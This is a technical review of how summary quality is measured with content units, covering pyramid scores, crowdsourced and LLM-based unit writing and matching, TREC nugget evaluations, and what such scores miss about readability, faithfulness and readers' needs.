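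Part of the improvement comes from averaging, since a mistake about one clause has little effect on a score built from many. That is an advantage, but it doesn't mean that graders understood each clause the same way. The ratings of whole story summaries also came from an earlier study with different graders. To save work, Krishna and colleagues tried using a random half of the clauses. The resulting ranking of summaries had a Kendall's tau of 0.89 with the ranking from all the clauses.

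Smaller units matter less for ranking systems than for judging single summaries. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* compares human-written SCUs with whole reference sentences, using a language model to decide whether each unit was present. These are the correlations with human pyramid scores:

| Collection | Systems: SCUs | Systems: sentences | Single summaries: SCUs | Single summaries: sentences |
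|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSumm | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| PyrXSum | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| TAC 2009 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

PyrXSum's references have only about two sentences each, so a sentence is a very coarse unit. In TAC 2009, the references for a topic contain about 27 sentences and 32 SCUs, so there is little to gain from splitting the sentences into SCUs. The comparison slightly favours SCUs because the model had trained on SCUs from an earlier TAC.

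ACUs and question-answer pairs also give similar rankings of systems. Of the ten pairs of systems graded with both methods, nine came out in the same order. For individual summaries, however, the average Kendall's tau between the methods was only 0.44, so the choice of unit can easily decide which summary scores higher.

Research on fact-checking machine-written text has the same problem. *Molecular Facts* (2024) notes that "atomic fact" usually has no rigorous definition, and that the average number of claims drawn from the same biographies ranges from 20.2 to 32.9 depending on the method. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) reports that the choice of method changes the biographies' factuality scores, even though the text is identical. In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024) give an example of a one-sentence summary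 that scores 1/5 for factual support when divided into claims and 7/12 when divided into question-answer pairs.

More detailed instructions may not be enough to make people divide a text the same way. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, revised their guidelines several times, but annotators still differed over how finely to split conditions and lists, and whether to repeat the context in each fact. Only three documents had two human annotators, so the size of the problem is uncertain. *VISTA* (2025) reports much better agreement, with an average F1 of 0.86 between annotators' lists of claims from conversations. But those annotators edited lists that software had drafted, and starting from the same draft may have raised their agreement.

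### What equal weights do to the score

When every unit counts equally, dividing a sentence more finely gives it more influence on the score. One reference had a sentence about the businessman Nick Loeb wanting to prevent the actress Sofía Vergara from destroying their embryos. It supplied two of the reference's nine ACUs, or 22% of the possible score, but seven of the 20 question-answer pairs, or 35%, because it contains three verbs ("wants", "prevent" and "destroying"). A summary that reported Loeb's aim earned all seven pairs, including one for wanting to prevent the destruction and others for preventing it.

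Merging repeated units would solve part of this problem. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) does this when checking facts. Its software might split a sentence about Ronaldo winning two trophies with Corinthians into two facts, each of which repeats that he played for the club. Counting the repeated part once gives three units instead of four. The paper found that merging brought its scores closer to human judgements of factuality. Merging prevents double counting, but it does not show whether the club or the trophies matter more.

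The pyramid method gets that information from several writers because a single reference can't provide it. If the DUC 2005 organisers had used only one of their seven references and weighted its units equally, about a third of the score (ten of the 32 units in an average reference) would have depended on facts that none of the other six writers included. Even if graders agreed more often on whether a summary contained those facts, the facts would be no more important.

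Liu, Fabbri and colleagues plan to explore weights for ACUs. Deriving weights from several references would require someone to decide which units from different writers state the same fact. ACUs and QAPyramid both save work by skipping that step.

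## Can crowd workers or language models do the content-unit annotation?

Crowd workers and language models can both check whether a summary contains given facts well enough to rank most systems roughly correctly, but they are less reliable on individual summaries. Language models can also write content units that people rate as highly as human-written ones, but scores based on those units match human scores less closely. There is little evidence on whether software can tell which facts deserve the most weight.

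Annotators using the pyramid method write the units, decide which units different references share, and match the units to each system's summary. ACUs and QAPyramid avoid the second step by giving every unit the same weight. Another approach also avoids this step but keeps the weights, at least on average.

### Crowd workers and a sample of facts

In *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, Ori Shapira and colleagues introduced a method now known as LitePyramids:

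1. Two crowd workers read each reference summary. Each writes eight short statements of important facts, copying from the text where possible.
2. Software removes statements that are too long or that repeat another from the same reference. About 13 remain per reference, or 51 for a topic with four references.
3. The researchers draw a sample of 32 statements for the topic.
4. Five workers read a system's summary and say whether they can infer each statement from it.
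5. The researchers discard workers who disagree with the others too often and take the majority answer, counting a tie as "not present".
6. The score is the share of the statements that are present.

Nobody merges or weights the statements, because sampling them has much the same effect. If a fact appears in all four references and workers write it down each time, it supplies four of the 51 statements. The sample will contain 2.5 of those on average, compared with 0.6 for a fact from only one reference. This 4 to 1 ratio matches the weights in a pyramid. On a single topic, though, the weighting is rough. The fact from one reference has a 37% chance of missing the sample, and the fact from all four could count anywhere from zero to four times.

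Workers also leave facts out. A 250-word reference in DUC 2005 contained about 32 SCUs, more than twice the number of statements LitePyramids collects from each reference. Shapira and colleagues found that the sample seemed to lack important information for some topics, which lowered systems' scores unfairly.

They tested the method on ten topics from DUC 2005 and all 20 from DUC 2006, and calculated how well its scores for the systems matched the original pyramid scores. They did the same for the responsiveness scores given by NIST's experts.

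| Correlation with pyramid scores | LitePyramids | Expert responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 2005, scores (Pearson) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2005, ranks (Spearman) | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 2006, scores (Pearson) | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 2006, ranks (Spearman) | 0.69 | 0.40 |

The 2006 results favour LitePyramids, but they don't show that it is a better measure of quality. LitePyramids scores ought to be closer to pyramid scores than responsiveness is, because both methods count facts from reference summaries and responsiveness doesn't use references. The correlations are also imprecise, because there were only 22 systems in 2006. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.46 to 0.89 for the correlation of 0.74, and about 0.24 to 0.82 for the correlation of 0.60.

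Repeating the matching gave better evidence of reliability. New judgements for eight systems changed their scores by 10% on average. In a similar experiment by Gillick and Liu, crowd workers' responsiveness scores changed by 24%. But the repeat used the same statements, so it doesn't show how much the scores would change if different workers wrote the statements.

Writing the statements cost $4.80 per topic. Matching cost $5.40 per summary, or $108 for one system's summaries of 20 topics. Most of the saving over trained annotators came from the writing, which took trained annotators several hours per pyramid. Matching by trained annotators paid $10 an hour would have cost about the same as matching by five crowd workers, at the speed NIST estimated. Using three crowd workers instead of five would have cost less, but the correlations with the pyramid scores were 0.06 to 0.08 lower with three.

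### News articles with one reference

*Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) adapted LitePyramids to CNN/DailyMail, where each article has a single reference. Sampling units can't approximate the pyramid's weights there, because no fact can appear in more than one reference. The researchers therefore wrote out all the units themselves, about 10.5 per reference, and counted them equally. To build the collection, called REALSumm, they took summaries of 100 articles from 25 systems and had four crowd workers check each summary for these units.

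The researchers divided one reference, about Bayern Munich's 6–1 win over Porto in the Champions League, into 13 units. Workers judged that a summary by the BART model contained seven of them, including "Bayern Munich progressed in the competition". The summary reported the win but did not say that the team had progressed, and in a contest over two matches, a team can win the second and still be eliminated. Workers who follow football may have inferred this unit without noticing, even though the original LitePyramids instructions discouraged using general knowledge.

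Krippendorff's alpha was 0.66 after the researchers removed, for each article, the worker who most often disagreed with the majority, which inflates the figure. Alpha was lower for extractive systems, which copy sentences from the article (0.57), than for abstractive ones, which write their own (0.72). The researchers had expected extractive summaries to be easier to check and paid workers less for them.

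Bhandari and colleagues used these judgements to test automatic metrics, and the results contradicted those from NIST's older TAC data. On TAC, the best metrics were MoverScore, which uses language models to compare the meanings of words, and JS-2, which compares how often pairs of adjacent words occur. On REALSumm, ROUGE-2 did best overall, while MoverScore and JS-2 had correlations of about 0.1 with human scores for extractive systems. *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (Zhang and Bansal, 2021) reports system-level correlations across all 25 REALSumm systems of 0.96 for ROUGE-2 and 0.44 for MoverScore. On TAC 2009, the correlations were 0.94 for ROUGE-2 and 0.97 for MoverScore.

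Older studies had also usually found that metrics were better at comparing systems than at comparing individual summaries, but for the extractive systems in REALSumm most metrics were better at comparing summaries. Bhandari and colleagues warn that developers may be fitting their metrics to particular datasets. The human standard had also changed, from weighted units based on four references to equally weighted units based on one, which may explain part of the difference. REALSumm included only 11 extractive systems, and no metric was significantly better than the others on them.

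### Software that matches units to summaries

Matching is the obvious job to automate, because people have to repeat it for every new system. In the LitePyramids test on DUC 2006, matching accounted for $2,376 of the $2,472 cost.

Zhang and Bansal kept the human-written units and gave the matching to a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text implies another. They first trained it further on people's decisions about which units were present in summaries. The score is

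score = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where w is a unit's weight and p is the model's probability that the summary implies it. Suppose a pyramid about a hurricane has three units: the deaths (weight 4), the day it struck (3) and the ruined harvest (1). If the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is (3.6 + 0.6 + 0.1) / 8, or 0.54. Unlike a person, the model can give partial credit, but this reflects its uncertainty and not how much of the fact the summary contains.

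Zhang and Bansal also tried replacing some or all of the human units with ones that software extracted. The table gives average summary-level correlations with human pyramid scores on four collections. PyrXSum, which they made, has 100 very short news summaries as references.

| Units that the model matched | TAC 2008 | TAC 2009 | REALSumm | PyrXSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
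| Human-written for half the sentences | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Extracted by software | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| None (best of 15 other metrics) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

With human-written units, the model matched people's scores better than the other metrics did on all four collections, with system-level correlations between 0.89 and 0.97. The model still differed considerably from people on individual summaries, especially in REALSumm, though some of that difference must come from errors in the human scores.

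Without the extra training, the correlation fell from 0.77 to 0.62 on TAC 2008 and from 0.64 to 0.56 on REALSumm, but it hardly changed on PyrXSum. Developers may not need new human judgements for every collection, however, because a model trained only on TAC 2008 reached correlations of 0.61 on REALSumm and 0.71 on PyrXSum.

### Software that writes the units

Zhang and Bansal extracted units with software that does semantic role labelling, the verb-by-verb analysis on which QAPyramid's questions are based. This works badly when a sentence attaches many facts to one verb. One PyrXSum reference is a single sentence about the Netherlands midfielder Wesley Sneijder joining the French football club Nice on a free transfer. People divided it into five units, including his position and his nationality. The software produced two, one about joining Nice and one about the free transfer, and both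 began with "Netherlands midfielder Wesley Sneijder". A summary that got his nationality wrong could therefore lose credit for both units.

For the half-human version, Zhang and Bansal trained another model to predict from a sentence's length and grammar how well the software would divide it. They kept people's units for the half of the sentences with the worst predictions. This lowered the correlation by only 0.01 on the TAC collections but by 0.10 on PyrXSum.

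In *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, Marcel Nawrath and colleagues tested two other ways to write units. In the first, they gave GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 one example and asked it to split a reference into short sentences. In the second, they used abstract meaning representation, which turns a sentence into a graph of events and participants. Software divided the graph into parts and wrote a sentence for each. From a headline about Godfrey Elfwick, whom a programme had recruited through Twitter, the software produced two units, one that he was recruited and one that he would appear on the programme, but left Twitter out of both.

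For ten references, three of the researchers rated whether the units were well formed, descriptive and free of invented content. Two of them then each rated units for 20 more references. Ratings for GPT-4's units and human ones did not differ significantly, and both were significantly higher than ratings for units from either kind of sentence analysis.

Nawrath and colleagues then had an inference model match all the units to summaries. These are the summary-level correlations with human pyramid scores:

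| Units | REALSumm | PyrXSum | TAC 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Semantic role labelling | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Abstract meaning representation | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.70 |

The choice of unit hardly mattered for comparing systems, since every kind in the table had a correlation of at least 0.92. For individual summaries, human units were clearly better on PyrXSum, which has the shortest references. Nawrath and colleagues suspect that human units have some quality their ratings did not capture.

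But the test also favored human units, because the human scores in these collections came from people matching those same units. Perfect matching would reproduce the scores exactly with those units, but not with a different list that was equally good. Two kinds of human-made unit can rank individual summaries quite differently, as ACUs and question-answer pairs did. The correlations therefore can't show whether units are worse or just different, and Zhang and Bansal's comparison has the same problem. A fairer test would use scores based on units from another person.

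Newer models produce units closer to human ones. *SCURank* (Wang, Lin and Kao, 2026) matched each human unit to the closest machine-written one and measured how many words the two shared. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.70 on REALSumm after seeing one example and 0.76 after three, compared with 0.61 for GPT-4 in the earlier study. But shared words are weak evidence of quality. Semantic role labelling had beaten GPT-4 on REALSumm by this measure, even though Nawrath and colleagues' raters strongly preferred GPT-4's units.

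### Software that decides which facts writers share

SCURank also automates the weights. Its purpose is to rank summaries so that a small model can learn from the better ones, and it uses other machine-written summaries in place of human references. Nine language models each summarise an article, and GPT-4o-mini splits the summaries into units. Software converts the units into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, groups similar ones into clusters, and gives each unit a weight equal to the size of its cluster. A summary's score is

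score = total weight of its units / √(length of the summary)

This resembles the pyramid method with nine writers, except that repetition can raise the score. Suppose three summaries each mention a hurricane's deaths once. The cluster has three units, and each summary earns 3. If one of the summaries mentions the deaths twice, the cluster grows to four units and that summary earns 8. Dividing by length offsets only part of this increase.

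The nine models are also less independent than nine human writers would be. Three came from OpenAI, two from Google and two from Meta, and models from one company may tend to include the same facts. If so, a fact could receive a high weight because of that shared tendency.

Wang and colleagues ran the procedure five times on the same 1,000 sets of summaries, and alpha between the rankings was 0.85. When they asked GPT-4o-mini to rank the summaries directly, alpha was 0.96 if the summaries stayed in the same order, but 0.03 if the order was shuffled. Counting units avoids this sensitivity to order. In tests with people, graders generally preferred summaries by a model trained on SCURank's rankings to those by a model trained on the direct rankings. This supports the procedure as a whole, but doesn't show whether people would have grouped the units the same way.

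Eğin and Onan (2026) had far more human writers in *TR-EduVSum*, collecting 3,281 summaries of 82 Turkish computer science lectures from 138 students, an average of 40 per lecture. Software split the summaries into sentences, grouped those with similar meanings, and weighted each group by the share of students who contributed to it. It then built a reference summary from one representative sentence in each of the top five groups.

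With 40 writers, chance should affect the weights much less than with four. The software counts students instead of sentences, so a student who repeats a point doesn't raise its weight. But its units are whole sentences, and a sentence that contains two facts can join only one group. Eğin and Onan used automatic measures to compare the finished references with other summaries. References built from the most widely shared groups were more similar to summaries by GPT-5.1 and Google's Flash 2.5 than those from less popular groups. This suggests that the weights partly reflect importance, but it doesn't show that the software grouped sentences correctly.

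### Language models and NIST's assessors

NIST's Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) provides large comparisons of people and language models at both writing and matching units. TREC tests systems that search for documents and write an answer based on them, which is similar to summarising several articles to answer a reader's question. The units, called nuggets, are facts that belong in the answer. An assessor labels each nugget "vital" or "okay", whereas the pyramid method weights each unit by the number of writers who included it.

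Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, had GPT-4o do every step of the annotation for TREC 2024. It wrote and labelled nuggets for each topic, kept up to 20, and marked whether an answer supported each one fully, partly or not at all. The main score was the share of vital nuggets with full support. The researchers compared GPT-4o's rankings of 45 entries with rankings from NIST's assessors, who matched all the nuggets by hand. The assessors had edited a draft list from GPT-4o for 36 topics, which took about an hour per topic, and had written the nuggets from scratch for another 20, which took about two and a half hours per topic.

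Kendall's tau between the fully automatic ranking and the assessors' ranking was 0.89 on the topics with edited nuggets, which means the two rankings ordered roughly 6% of pairs differently. Within single topics, the average tau was only 0.49. It rose to 0.66 when GPT-4o did only the matching, using the edited nuggets, so much of the disagreement within topics had come from the model's selection of nuggets. Pradeep and colleagues concluded that their method was inadequate for diagnosing individual answers.

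GPT-4o was somewhat stricter than the assessors. With the edited nuggets, it found full support in 27% of cases, compared with 36% for the assessors, mostly because it chose "partial support" much more often. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published percentages, was between about 0.5 and 0.6. Only one assessor matched the nuggets for each topic, so it isn't clear whether two assessors would have agreed any better.

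A different model made the opposite error in 2025. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in writing reports from news in four languages. NIST's assessors wrote the nuggets as questions with answers, and both the assessors and Llama 3 70B matched them to short reports. The organisers' own system covered 23% of the nuggets according to the assessors and 50% according to the model. Kendall's tau between the assessors' and the model's rankings by nugget coverage was 0.55. A version of tau that allows for close scores was lower, at 0.42, so near-ties don't explain the disagreement.

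Matching was one cause, and citations were another. A nugget counted only if the report also cited a document that supported the sentence, and the assessors were stricter about citations too. An error in assigning the work left about a third of the citation judgements undone, and GPT-5 Mini was used to make them. Still, the results from 2024 and 2025 suggest that no single correction for strictness will work for every model and task.

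In a trial run of the same contest, language models turned passages that assessors had highlighted into an average of 146 questions per report request. In the main contest, assessors wrote the questions themselves for a different set of requests, and the average was 16. A longer list gives minor details far more influence unless someone weights them, though it isn't necessarily wrong.

The main contest's automatic scoring still relied on human-written nuggets. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which presents a method for generating nuggets, therefore describes earlier results from the same scoring software as only partly automated. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) favours this division of labour, in which software does the matching and people control what it matches. It also raises concerns about a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people approve a model's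 work without really checking it.

That risk matters when edited nuggets are used as the human standard. In 2024, the fully automatic ranking agreed less with the assessors' ranking on the 20 topics where they wrote nuggets from scratch (a tau of 0.73) than on a sample of 20 topics where they edited GPT-4o's draft (0.83). Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the draft may have anchored the assessors' choices. They also argue that an hour of editing per topic shows that the assessors thought carefully, but even a careful editor can overlook a fact that the draft omitted.

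*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of automation for the following year's contest. In the most manual, assessors did the matching but started from nuggets that language models had drafted. Lawrie and colleagues kept human-written nuggets as the standard. For 2026 they planned a separate task in which systems would propose questions that a report should answer, and assessors would count how many human nuggets those questions covered.

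## What does content-unit scoring miss about a summary's quality?

A summary can score highly on content units even if it reads badly, contains false claims or leaves out what a particular reader needs. This is a problem of validity (whether a measurement captures what somebody wants to know) rather than reliability (whether repeating it gives the same result). For example, two people who count the words in a summary will agree almost perfectly, but a word count is a poor measure of quality.

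Content units are much more relevant to a summary's quality than word counts, but agreement about them doesn't guarantee that they measure quality well either. In RoSE, workers agreed well about which ACUs a summary contained. GPT-3's summaries contained relatively few, yet workers who rated summaries without a reference liked GPT-3's best.

Nenkova and colleagues designed the pyramid score to measure content selection, the choice of which facts to include, and assumed that somebody would grade the language separately. This is a good defence against complaints about readability, but a weaker one against complaints about whether a summary is true or suits the reader's purpose.

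### Readability

Conroy and Dang (2008), in *Mind the Gap*, found that a system could match people on an automatic content score while assessors still thought its summaries much worse. They studied the DUC evaluations from 2005 to 2007, in which systems answered a question by summarising 25 to 50 articles in 250 words. The systems' ROUGE scores rose until the best were statistically indistinguishable from people's. But when NIST's assessors rated from 1 to 5 how well the content met the need for information, every system was still significantly worse than people.

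The assessors also wrote the human summaries, and they favoured their own. In 2007 they gave their own summaries an average score of 4.87 and other people's 4.65. They graded their own work only about a quarter of the time, so this raised the human average by less than 0.1. It therefore explains little of the gap between the human summaries and the 32 systems, which averaged about 2.6.

Broken endings may explain more of it. Many systems stopped in the middle of a sentence when they reached the word limit. Conroy and Dang compared them with systems that finished their last sentence:

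| Average score in 2007 | 15 systems that ended with a full sentence | 17 systems that ended with a fragment | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality (1–5) | 3.88 | 3.24 | 0.011 |
| Content responsiveness (1–5) | 2.79 | 2.46 | 0.021 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.098 | 0.092 | 0.408 |

Assessors were supposed to consider language only where it interfered with the information, so a fragment should have lowered a summary's rating little more than the missing words warranted. But the table doesn't prove that the fragments caused the lower ratings. Developers who took care over the last sentence may have been more careful with the rest too. A better test would be to cut off the endings of some summaries and have assessors grade both versions.

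This evidence is about ROUGE, and the pyramid score did not have this problem. In DUC 2005, summaries written by people had pyramid scores more than twice as high as the best system's. A system that copies sentences can share many word pairs with a reference without expressing the same facts, and an annotator will notice. But an annotator who is only looking for content units has no reason to mark a summary down for a broken ending.

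Grading language separately, as Nenkova and colleagues intended, solves most of this problem, and NIST did so throughout these years. It may also reduce the effect of language on the content score. In 2006, assessors gave each summary one score for content and another for overall quality. In 2007 they had time only for the content score, and its correlation with grammaticality across systems rose from 0.33 to 0.60. Conroy and Dang suspect that assessors had let language influence their judgement of content. The rise could be due to chance, because there were so few systems. Still, an annotator who checks facts one at a time should be less influenced by language.

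Separate scores for content and writing still don't show how much a reader would mind a badly written summary with good content. Conroy and Dang found that the combination of measures that best predicted overall responsiveness included people's ratings of grammaticality and focus as well as ROUGE scores. The weights in that combination came from NIST's assessors, and other readers might want different ones.

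Graders cannot always separate content from language. Suppose a summary says that "the president's deal ended it" without having mentioned the shutdown of Philippine Airlines. An annotator who has the pyramid's list of units may realise that "it" means the shutdown and give credit for the deal, even though a reader who has only the summary would learn almost nothing. Nenkova and colleagues also say that their definition of ideal content ignores constraints on the order of facts, so a summary could contain all the right facts in an order that makes them hard to follow.

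### Truth to the source

A summary can get a perfect pyramid score even if it contains a false statement. Suppose four people write reference summaries about a hurricane. All four say that it struck on Tuesday and killed 34 people. Two mention the ruined coffee harvest and two mention the request for foreign aid. Nobody mentions the airport, which, according to the source, closed for a day.

The average reference has three units, and an ideal summary of three units has a weight of 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. Here are the scores of three summaries:

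| Summary | Modified pyramid score | Original pyramid score | Claims that the source supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hurricane struck on Tuesday, killed 34 people and ruined the coffee harvest | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 3 of 3 |
| The same, plus "The airport closed for a day" | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 4 of 4 |
| The same, plus "The airport closed for a year" | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 3 of 4 |

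Neither addition changes the modified score. Each lowers the original score by the same amount, because that score penalises any unit that isn't in the pyramid, true or false. If a summary misstates a fact that is in the pyramid, such as the number of deaths, it would get no credit for that unit. In the first summary, a wrong number of deaths would lower the modified score to 6/10, the same as leaving the deaths out. The original score would also fall to 6/10, compared with 6/8 for leaving them out, because the wrong number would count as a unit that isn't in the pyramid.

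Content-unit scoring doesn't check whether the source supports what a summary says. A separate check of language doesn't fill this gap, because "The airport closed for a year" is a good sentence even if the source doesn't support it. The gap mattered less when most systems copied whole sentences from news articles, since a copied sentence is usually as accurate as the article. It matters much more for systems that write their own sentences, so the pyramid method needs a check against the source in addition to the checks of content and language.

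Claim-by-claim checking reverses the direction of the comparison. Instead of looking for the references' facts in the summary, graders look for the summary's facts in the source:

1. Split the summary into short claims. Krishna and colleagues split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, which usually produced clauses.
2. Have a grader decide whether the source states or clearly implies each claim.
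3. Divide the number of supported claims by the total.

The last column of the hurricane table shows the result. This method needs no reference summary, but its weakness is the opposite of the pyramid method's. A summary that said only that there had been a hurricane would score 1 of 1.

Krishna and colleagues' graders agreed more about clauses than about whole summaries, most clearly for stories, where the two kinds of judgement came from different studies. For summaries of biomedical articles, the researchers collected both kinds themselves, which makes the comparison fairer, and the improvement was smaller. When graders judged clauses instead of whole summaries, the average standard deviation between them fell from 11.8 to 7.3 points out of 100 for models that could copy freely from the article, and from 11.7 to 9.3 for models that could not copy six words in a row. Graders may find it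 harder to agree on whether an article supports a claim when the summary has reworded it.

Krishna and colleagues also tested whether annotators were right, which agreement alone can't establish. They showed annotators 50 summaries with a planted error, such as a wrong name or an added negation, and 50 without one. The annotators judged the clauses correctly 93% of the time, which is good evidence that their judgments are valid for that kind of mistake. Errors such as reversing cause and effect, or turning "some patients" into "most patients", would probably be harder to catch.

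Helping annotators find the relevant passage made little difference. When software highlighted source sentences that seemed to match a clause, accuracy was 92%, and agreement was 0.64 instead of 0.71 (measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several graders). The highlights saved time on the first few clauses but not overall, probably because annotators soon knew the story well enough to find the passage themselves. Nearly all the annotators who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the whole source first.

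That reading takes time, which helps to explain why few researchers did this kind of checking. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long summaries, published between 2018 and 2022, and found that 73% included no human evaluation of long summaries. Of the rest, 37 had people judge whole summaries and only six had them judge smaller pieces.

Software now does much of the checking of summaries. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu and colleagues used four programs that split summaries into claims and look for evidence outside the source, for example by searching the web. They ran the programs on summaries that five recent language models wrote for 11,499 inputs, and on the human reference summaries. The human references scored higher on average under all four programs, by 0.04 to 0.13.

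Allowing evidence from outside the source changes what the score measures. One of the five collections pairs scientific papers with news articles about them. A journalist might add that a disease affects a million people, which is true but isn't in the paper. When Liu and colleagues allowed only the source as evidence, the human references in this collection scored below the models' average, but they no longer did when outside evidence was allowed.

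The right standard depends on how the summary will be used. A reader of science news may welcome correct background, but a doctor reading a summary of a patient's record needs to know that everything in it came from the record. Outside evidence can also be hard to find. Liu and colleagues note that web searches may turn up little about the Chinese novels in one of their other collections.

Both versions usually count every claim equally, so misstating how long the airport was closed lowers the score as much as wrongly reporting 34,000 deaths. Krishna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to claims critical to a summary's correctness, such as who took part in a medical trial and what treatment they received. But they point out that importance depends partly on the reader.

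### The reader's purpose

The weights in a pyramid score reflect which facts the writers chose, but a particular reader may most need a fact with a low weight, like the finding about knee surgery in the osteoarthritis summaries. Saying that the score covers only content selection doesn't excuse its neglect of the reader's purpose, because the choice of which facts to include is what it is supposed to measure.

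The pyramid method can take some account of what readers need. In DUC 2005, each topic came with a question, and the person who wrote the question also wrote one of NIST's summaries. The weights therefore reflected what several people thought would answer that question. But a family doctor and a researcher could ask the same question about a new vaccine, and the doctor might want the safety warnings while the researcher wanted the methods. An organiser could build a separate pyramid for each kind of reader, using reference summaries by people who share that reader's needs, but would need several more summaries for each.

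Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, tried to work out the required content from a description of the reader. Their Persona Recall score replaces the reference writers with a language model:

1. The model reads the source, the reader's question, and a profile that gives the reader's role, field and information needs.
2. It lists the information that this reader requires.
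3. It splits the summary into separate facts.
4. It calculates the share of the requirements that those facts cover.

A companion score, Persona Precision, is the share of the summary's facts that the model labels relevant to the reader. The two scores resemble the pyramid method's unweighted recall and precision, but the list of facts comes from a model's prediction of what is relevant to one reader, rather than from what several writers chose to include.

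To find out whether the scores matched what readers wanted, Cachola and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and undergraduates. Each volunteer described their background and asked questions they wanted answered. Software found ten relevant abstracts for each question. Two language models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3, each summarised the abstracts twice, once with the reader's profile and once without. The volunteer then chose between the summaries in two pairs and compared the winners, and could reject both summaries in any pair. The 140 questions produced 420 comparisons.

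Persona Recall did no better than chance at predicting the volunteers' choices. Its Krippendorff's alpha with them was −0.150 when a small model, Prometheus-7B, did the scoring and −0.087 when Llama did. Persona Precision had alphas of −0.150 and −0.105. The best of the other metrics, which tests how well a summary answers questions, reached only 0.173.

Cachola and colleagues interpret the negative values as systematic disagreement with readers, but ties could also have produced them. The volunteers rejected both summaries in only 9% of comparisons, so a metric that tied 60% of the pairs and ranked the rest at random would have an alpha of about −0.14. The persona scores still matched readers' choices poorly, but this doesn't show that they ranked the wrong summaries higher.

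The volunteers' choices provide some evidence that a summary's fit to its reader matters. In the final round, readers had an estimated 65% or so chance of preferring DeepSeek's tailored summary to its general one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from just over 50% to 77%. The choice of language model had a clearer effect. In the first round, readers chose DeepSeek's summary over Llama's 73% of the time. So these readers may have mostly liked qualities that any reader would like.

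Cachola and colleagues did not use agreement between volunteers as a test of quality, because people with different needs should prefer different summaries. That is reasonable, but it removes the usual way to detect careless grading. A better check would be to have each reader choose twice, since the same person with the same question should usually make the same choice.

Language models' predictions about readers therefore can't yet replace asking readers directly. Cachola and colleagues suggest that a better score would give more weight to what matters most to the reader and account for what the reader already knows. The pyramid method's weights come from the writers rather than the reader, and the method can't account for what the reader already knows.

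### How people grade current models

Researchers now often ask people to rate several qualities of each summary, which can show that a system is strong on one and weak on another. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, one of the largest recent examples, used 1,820 inputs, including novels, news, scientific talks and European Union laws. For each input, graders compared a human reference with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. They saw the six summaries in random order beside the source and did not know that a person had written one of them. Three crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and then ranked all six.

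To select these workers, Liu and colleagues had an expert with a relevant doctorate grade 20 examples for each collection, and applicants had to give similar scores on all four qualities. Only 167 of 787 passed. During the main task, the researchers sent reminders whenever alpha fell below 0.70 and excluded workers whose scores no longer matched the others'.

The final alphas were between 0.70 and 0.84, depending on the quality and the collection, compared with 0.41 for SummEval's experts before they saw each other's scores. But Liu and colleagues calculated them after removing the workers who disagreed most, so another group of graders would probably agree less. During selection, the panel also learned one expert's standard for each collection. Their high agreement shows that they applied that standard consistently, but a second expert might not have shared it.

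The human references beat every model in the overall rankings, but not on every quality. They led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness, and trailed GPT and Claude by 0.13 to 0.25 on coherence. In a follow-up with 120 inputs, Liu and colleagues also varied how they prompted the models. The table shows how often graders preferred the human reference, averaged over the five models:

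| Quality | Detailed prompt | One-sentence prompt | Model corrects its own draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 71% | 75% | 69% |
| Faithfulness | 68% | 74% | 64% |
| Coherence | 42% | 50% | 44% |
| Conciseness | 49% | 53% | 56% |

These results support Nenkova and colleagues' decision to separate content from language. In 2007, people wrote better than systems and also chose better content, so a single score would have ranked them correctly. Now one summary can be better written than another but have worse content, and a grader impressed by a model's fluent writing may not notice what it left out.

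Liu and colleagues argue that this is why earlier studies, which asked only for an overall preference, often found models' summaries as good as people's. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own graders also ranked the human summaries higher overall. Those graders may have thought harder about content because they also rated informativeness and faithfulness, but the choice of references and graders could matter just as much.

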